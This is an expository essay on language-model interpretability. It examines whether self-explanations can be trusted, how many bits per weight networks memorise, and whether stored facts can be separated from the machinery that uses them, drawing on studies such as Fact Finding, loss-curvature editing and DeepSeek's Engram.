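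But Sarkar's claim that accurate self-explanation is theoretically impossible goes too far. As a transformer writes each word, its attention can draw on activations from earlier positions. A model that explains its answer in the same conversation therefore has some access to the computation behind it, though whether it uses that access has to be tested. The explainers and oracles described above also receive activations directly, so they meet part of Sarkar's standard for a grounded explanation.

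But an explainer with access to the model can still be wrong. The oracle that invented a story about a brand name had the relevant activations as input. Sarkar is right that a confident explanation is still an output and needs its own evidence. He also thinks such explanations can prompt people to think critically about an answer, provided nobody presents them as a report of what happened inside the model.

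### What an independent check would need

A good check needs an answer that doesn't come from the explainer. Researchers can get one by planting a secret in a model, since they know what they planted, or by replacing part of a network's activations and recording what changes. But planted secrets may be easier to find than intentions that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test models differ from the originals in only a few simple ways.

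The checker also has to find out how much the explainer could have guessed. Qwen, for example, scored 59.9 per cent without the replacement activations. If an explainer does almost as well with the activations missing, or with activations from a different text, its answers are weak evidence about the activations.

Reconstruction is a partial check on a natural language autoencoder. Deleting true statements from its texts generally worsens the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too unreliable to show whether a particular statement is true. The two models might also develop a private code, in which words carry information that people can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the texts seem to carry information mainly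 through their ordinary meaning.

Changing the network provides stronger evidence. If an oracle reports that the capitals network has stored 60 degrees north for Oslo, an experimenter can overwrite that number with 10 degrees and see whether the network now places Oslo south of Rome. This tests whether the network uses the number, not just whether the oracle can produce a plausible latitude. The rhyme and reward edits are tests of this kind, although the rhyme edit worked only about half the time.

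The number of calls to check depends on how many errors there might be. If 10 of the 200 latitudes were wrong, checking 60 at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If only one were wrong, the chance would be 30 per cent. To be sure of finding a single error, the checker might have to verify every latitude against an atlas, and would then need all the facts that the explanation left in the network.

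## Whether stored facts can be separated from the machinery that uses them

Relative explanations and fact-only queries both depend on telling a network's facts apart from its machinery. The capitals network example assumes that the latitudes are stored in one place and compared in another. Language models develop their own arrangement during training, and nobody designs it to keep facts and machinery separate.

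### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training networks on invented biographies. For each imaginary person, a program picked a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from lists of known length. Naming one of 200 birth cities takes about 7.6 bits, and all the attributes together take about 47.6 bits. One person's details don't help predict another's, so the network has to memorise them.

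A network's loss shows how much the network has memorised. If its average loss on birth cities falls from 7.6 bits to 0.6, it has stored 7 bits about each person's city. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these reductions, divided by the number of weights, and got about 2 bits per weight for networks of many sizes and shapes, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they got about 1 bit per weight. Even networks without MLP layers, where researchers usually look for stored facts, came close to 2 bits.

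In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies. They trained transformers on larger and larger sets until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per weight seems to come from the methods. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both methods to the same networks, and the one from Morris and colleagues gave figures about 1.5 to 2.1 times higher. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers stored only about 0.78 bits of random data per weight. They reached that amount on a handful of dataset sizes, so they might store more with different training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least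 2 bits per weight for a small set of extra weights attached to a trained model.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the estimates imply the following capacities:

| What the networks memorised | Bits per weight | Capacity with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, in small transformers | 0.78 | about 5.5 billion bits |
| Invented biographies | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Random sequences of tokens | 3.6 | about 25 billion bits |

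Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A relative explanation could leave out up to 14 billion bits, which would take a person three and a half years to read without a break at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

A real model of this size probably holds fewer facts, because many facts appear far less than 1,000 times in its training data. Junk text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 appearances of each fact as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the start of each useful passage, they stored half as much.

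Measuring storage through loss can also mislead. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained networks whose weights could take only three values, and the measured storage of some fell to 6 per cent of an ordinary network's. They traced the drop to one item, the month of birth, which these networks never learned to predict. The weights behind that prediction grew out of control and sharply raised the loss, but every other prediction stayed the same, so the networks still had their other facts despite the low measurement.

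### Facts take up weights, and skills need steps

If facts and machinery are separate, changes to a network's design should affect them differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened, leaving out those whose answers a model could work out. Among 93 models of known size, the number of weights accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores.

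Small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning, and one with 7 billion weights can now match a 2023 model with 70 billion. On Li's questions, however, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculated that they should have risen by 1.29 points a month if facts were becoming as compressible as skills. This is good evidence for premise 2 of the length argument, that much of what a network learns resists compression, but only for the kind of fact Li selected. Most models also learn many things that people could partly guess.

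Looped transformers provide a second test. They run the same layers several times, which adds steps of computation without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looped transformers store about 2 bits per weight, as ordinary transformers do, but are better at tasks that require manipulating stored facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites another study in which looping improved reasoning more than memorisation.

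The amount a network can store depends mainly on its weights, while its skill in using facts also depends on how many steps it can take. The same weights could still serve both purposes. For example, a single weight could help store a birth date and also take part in a calculation.

### Athletes and their sports

The most detailed attempt to find the boundary inside a real model is *Fact Finding*, a series of posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in 2023. The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent when completing sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

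The researchers found that recall has three stages:

1. Attention modules in the first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token.
2. The MLPs in the next five layers convert the combined name into numbers that contain the athlete's sport in a form that is easy to read. A weighted sum of these numbers is enough to tell which sport it is.
3. Attention modules in later layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model has to name it.

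To check this account, they replaced parts of the model with simpler ones. Replacing the third stage with a fixed weighted sum lowered accuracy only from 100 to 98 per cent. They then removed all attention after the second layer and gave the model only the athlete's name. Accuracy was still 94 per cent if they kept enough of the later MLPs, and 85 per cent if they stopped after the fifth MLP of the lookup. For athletes with a two-token name, they could also replace the first stage with a sum of one set of numbers for the first name and another for the surname. The remaining five-layer lookup found the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

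This resembles the arrangement in the capitals network. The model retrieves an athlete's sport as soon as it reads the name, whether or not anyone has asked about it, and a separate mechanism uses the result later. A reader could use the five-layer lookup to get an athlete's sport without learning anything about the rest of the model.

### What the team could not explain

The team also tried to learn how the five layers look up the sport, but mostly failed. This is hard because the lookup has to respond to whole names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but somebody called Michael Duncan may not, so the network can't just add evidence for "Michael" to evidence for "Duncan".

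Researchers at Google DeepMind first considered whether individual neurons (single units in a layer) recognise a combination of names and directly output everything the model has learned about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. Across nine facts about him, however, the neurons that mattered for one were mostly unimportant for the others. Cutting the connections between the five layers also made recall worse, so the layers build on one another's results.

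They also considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, which the later layers then look up. Pure scrambling would treat famous and unknown names alike and would hide the sport until the lookup began. But known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones, and the sport became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. Some scrambling seems to happen, because each layer's output depends on the combination of names much more than a simple sum would. However, the hypothesis that the layers partly scramble names makes few predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

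One neuron responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and switching it off made the model noticeably worse at naming baseball. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", and it accounted for only a small part of the lookup.

### Why a lookup may have no steps to interpret

In a later post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they should have expected this. They distinguish features that many examples share, such as an edge in a photograph, from features that identify a single example, such as being LeBron James. A network that recognises objects can use edges as an intermediate step, because edges help with photographs it has never seen. Shared features don't help with pure memorisation, where, for example, you can't use LeBron James's team to work out Donovan Mitchell's.

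When a network memorises, its intermediate results don't have to correspond to any concept. We can always describe a neuron by listing its response to every athlete, for instance 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is then a sum of many such lists. This description is accurate, but it is also a lookup table, longer than the table of athletes and sports it was meant to explain.

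The argument is convincing for facts that are truly arbitrary. Surprise accounting supports a similar conclusion, since a lookup table is acceptable under it when nothing shorter explains the behaviour. But the argument doesn't show that the lookup has no structure. For example, each neuron might be a poor predictor whose errors cancel out when combined with those of the others. This would be a fact about how the network stores information, even though no single neuron's behaviour meant anything. The researchers agree that such structure is possible, but they doubt that anyone can search for it efficiently or that finding it would help much in practice.

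Most real memorisation is also less pure than this. English plurals usually end in "s", so a network has to memorise only exceptions such as "children". An athlete's name may hint at where the athlete comes from and which sports are popular there. We can hope to interpret these rules of thumb, but not the list of exceptions.

After six or seven months of full-time work, the team advised other researchers to treat this kind of lookup as a black box, studying which facts come out and how later layers use them without explaining how the lookup works internally. Researchers already treat a model's first step this way, where it looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers. The team saw the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model, which DeepMind gave up two years later.

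This advice makes relative explanations practical, at least for facts about athletes, because researchers can use the box without understanding it. But the box may also return things that nobody thought to test. The team studied one simple kind of fact and warned that facts requiring several steps of recall might work differently.

### Recall adds up several sources

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied what happens after the lookup in the same model. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model has to choose "Italy" over other things it associates with the Colosseum, such as "Rome", and over other countries, such as "Spain". The paper found a less orderly process than a mechanism that uses the question to select the one fact it asks for.

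Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, whatever the question is. One of them still raises the score of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads attend mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of which building the sentence is about. A third group does both, and the MLPs also raise the scores of many countries.

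None of these contributions has to be right by itself. Suppose the heads that look at "Colosseum" add 2 points each to "Rome" and "Italy", and the heads that look at "country" add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" has the highest total, 4 points, although each group of heads gave another answer just as many points. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several other models. They also found preliminary signs that, in larger models, the heads that respond to the question pay more attention to the subject.

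This part of the machinery has a short description, "add up what fits the subject and what fits the question", which helps relative explanations. But the heads that respond to "country" contain facts of their own, since they have to store which words are names of countries. When the question is about a capital, the heads also promote certain cities more than others, largely regardless of which country the prompt names. A researcher who took only the output of the early lookup as given would still have to account for these facts inside the machinery.

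### Removing what few inputs use

Another way to look for a boundary is to remove stored material and see which abilities survive. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that doesn't require a list of what to remove.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, changing the weights in certain directions raises the loss on it steeply, and those directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to matter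 for only a few inputs.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, using about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the low-curvature parts of the MLP weights in three layers. The model had been able to continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word, and after the edit it could continue 3.4 per cent. Its loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.26 bits per token.

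The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 per cent |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99 per cent |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 per cent |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66 to 74 per cent |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16 per cent |

The difference between the second and third rows supports the idea that stored facts can be separated from the machinery that uses them. Both rows cover questions about facts, but the model's score fell much less when it could read the answer in a text than when it had to supply the fact itself. Scores changed by only a few points on the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78 per cent on the least common, such as the chief executive of a company.

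Arithmetic, which people usually think of as a general skill, doesn't fit this pattern. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it added the three numbers to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, the edit lowered the model's mathematics score from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent but hardly changed its computer science score.

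Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. They cite one study in which language models added numbers with trigonometry and another in which models relied on many narrow rules of thumb. The edit doesn't show which explanation is right, because the weights involved would have low average curvature in either case.

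This is also the main limit of the method as a test of whether facts can be separated from machinery. It ranks weights by how many inputs use them, which puts rare facts and arithmetic near the bottom and common facts near the top, along with much of the machinery. The model kept most of its factual answers after the edit, so it was far from being machinery without facts.

The choice of curvature may matter less than it seems. A simpler edit that ignores curvature and removes the smallest components of certain weights reduced recitation of the same passages to 3.0 per cent. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit erases memories completely, since further training might bring them back.

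The cleanest result came from an image recogniser trained with random labels on a tenth of its photographs. After the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5 per cent of these photographs, down from 81.6 per cent, and the correct label to 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network could do without the memorised material because it was useless for every other input, which is rarely true of facts about the world.

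### Models with a memory of their own

Developers can build a boundary between facts and machinery into a model instead of looking for one after training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek does this with a module called Engram. At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, uses a fixed formula to convert them into addresses in a large table, and fetches the numbers stored there. The model then compares these numbers with the context and gives them little weight if they don't fit.

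The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation per token. In one, Engram's table held 5.7 billion of the weights. When they switched the table off after training, this model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 per cent on tests of reading comprehension. This gap is much wider than the gap between recalled and supplied facts in the curvature experiment, as one would expect if training had moved many of the facts into the table.

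Switching off a part that a model has always relied on can also disrupt the model's other parts. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrate on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, where the effect was clearest, and warn that results on mixed tasks may be unreliable. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the model's arithmetic depends on the table.

With the table switched on, the model improved more on reasoning than on recall in these tests. Compared with the model without a table, its score on PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 per cent. Its score rose from 50.9 to 55.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 28.3 to 30.7 on a test of competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table does work that would otherwise take up layers. An ordinary model uses several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of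 Wales" as one particular person. With Engram, the fifth layer's internal numbers resembled those of about the twelfth layer in the model without a table, which left more layers for reasoning.

If this explanation is right, the machinery of an ordinary model does a lot of work just to look things up. The facts and the machinery compete for the same layers, so moving some facts elsewhere changes the machinery too. A relative explanation of the model with a table might therefore not fit an ordinary model that gives the same answers.

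Engram also doesn't separate facts from skills. It responds to names such as "Alexander the Great", but also to stock phrases such as "By the way", and the rest of the model can still answer some factual questions without it. The model also needs both parts. When the researchers varied the table's share of the weights that sit idle at any one moment, predictions were best at about 20 to 25 per cent and got worse when the table had most of them.

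Engram's addresses depend only on the text, which helps a querying explanation because a reader can work out in advance every entry the model will fetch. A reader who wanted to know what the model had stored about Astana, for example, would know where to look. But the entries are lists of numbers that somebody still has to decode, and several phrases can share an address.

Researchers will be able to study this in larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram tables, and *NGM* (2026) lists several similar designs, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The developers mainly wanted to add capacity with little extra computation, so nothing in the models' training is meant to put all the facts, or only facts, in the tables.

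### Which kinds of knowledge come apart

The separation is clearest between recalling a little-known fact and reasoning about information in the prompt. The curvature edit removed weights from an ordinary model, and the Engram experiment switched off a part built for lookup, but both damaged recall far more than reading. Simple facts about a named person or thing also separate well in another sense. In Pythia, an athlete's sport becomes readable at a definite place before the machinery that answers the question uses it.

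For a relative explanation, finding where a fact becomes readable in the network matters more than finding a boundary between the weights that store facts and the weights that use them. If researchers can find that place and show that later layers read the fact there, they can take the fact as given, even if the weights that produced it also do other work. They can then test the explanation by overwriting the fact at that place. So far, researchers have mapped this in detail for only a few simple types of fact.

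Very common knowledge is harder to separate from the machinery. It survived the curvature edit almost intact, and the heads that promote countries or capitals contain some of it. It is easy to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the model may store this fact in weights that it also uses for many other things. Rules with exceptions, such as English plurals, combine machinery with a list of exceptions.

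"Fact" can refer to how a model stores something or to the kind of information it is, and arithmetic shows that the two can differ. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of their sums would take about 65,000 bits at 8 bits each. A model with a capacity of 14 billion bits could hold more than 200,000 such tables, so it could easily memorise the sums. They would then be stored as facts, even though a short rule generates all of them and none depends on the world.

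The length argument concerns information that nobody can derive from anything shorter. The experiments detect a different property, which is how a network stores and uses information. If a researcher took as given everything that the curvature edit damaged, the explanation would leave out facts about many company executives, as intended, but it would also leave out how the model does addition.
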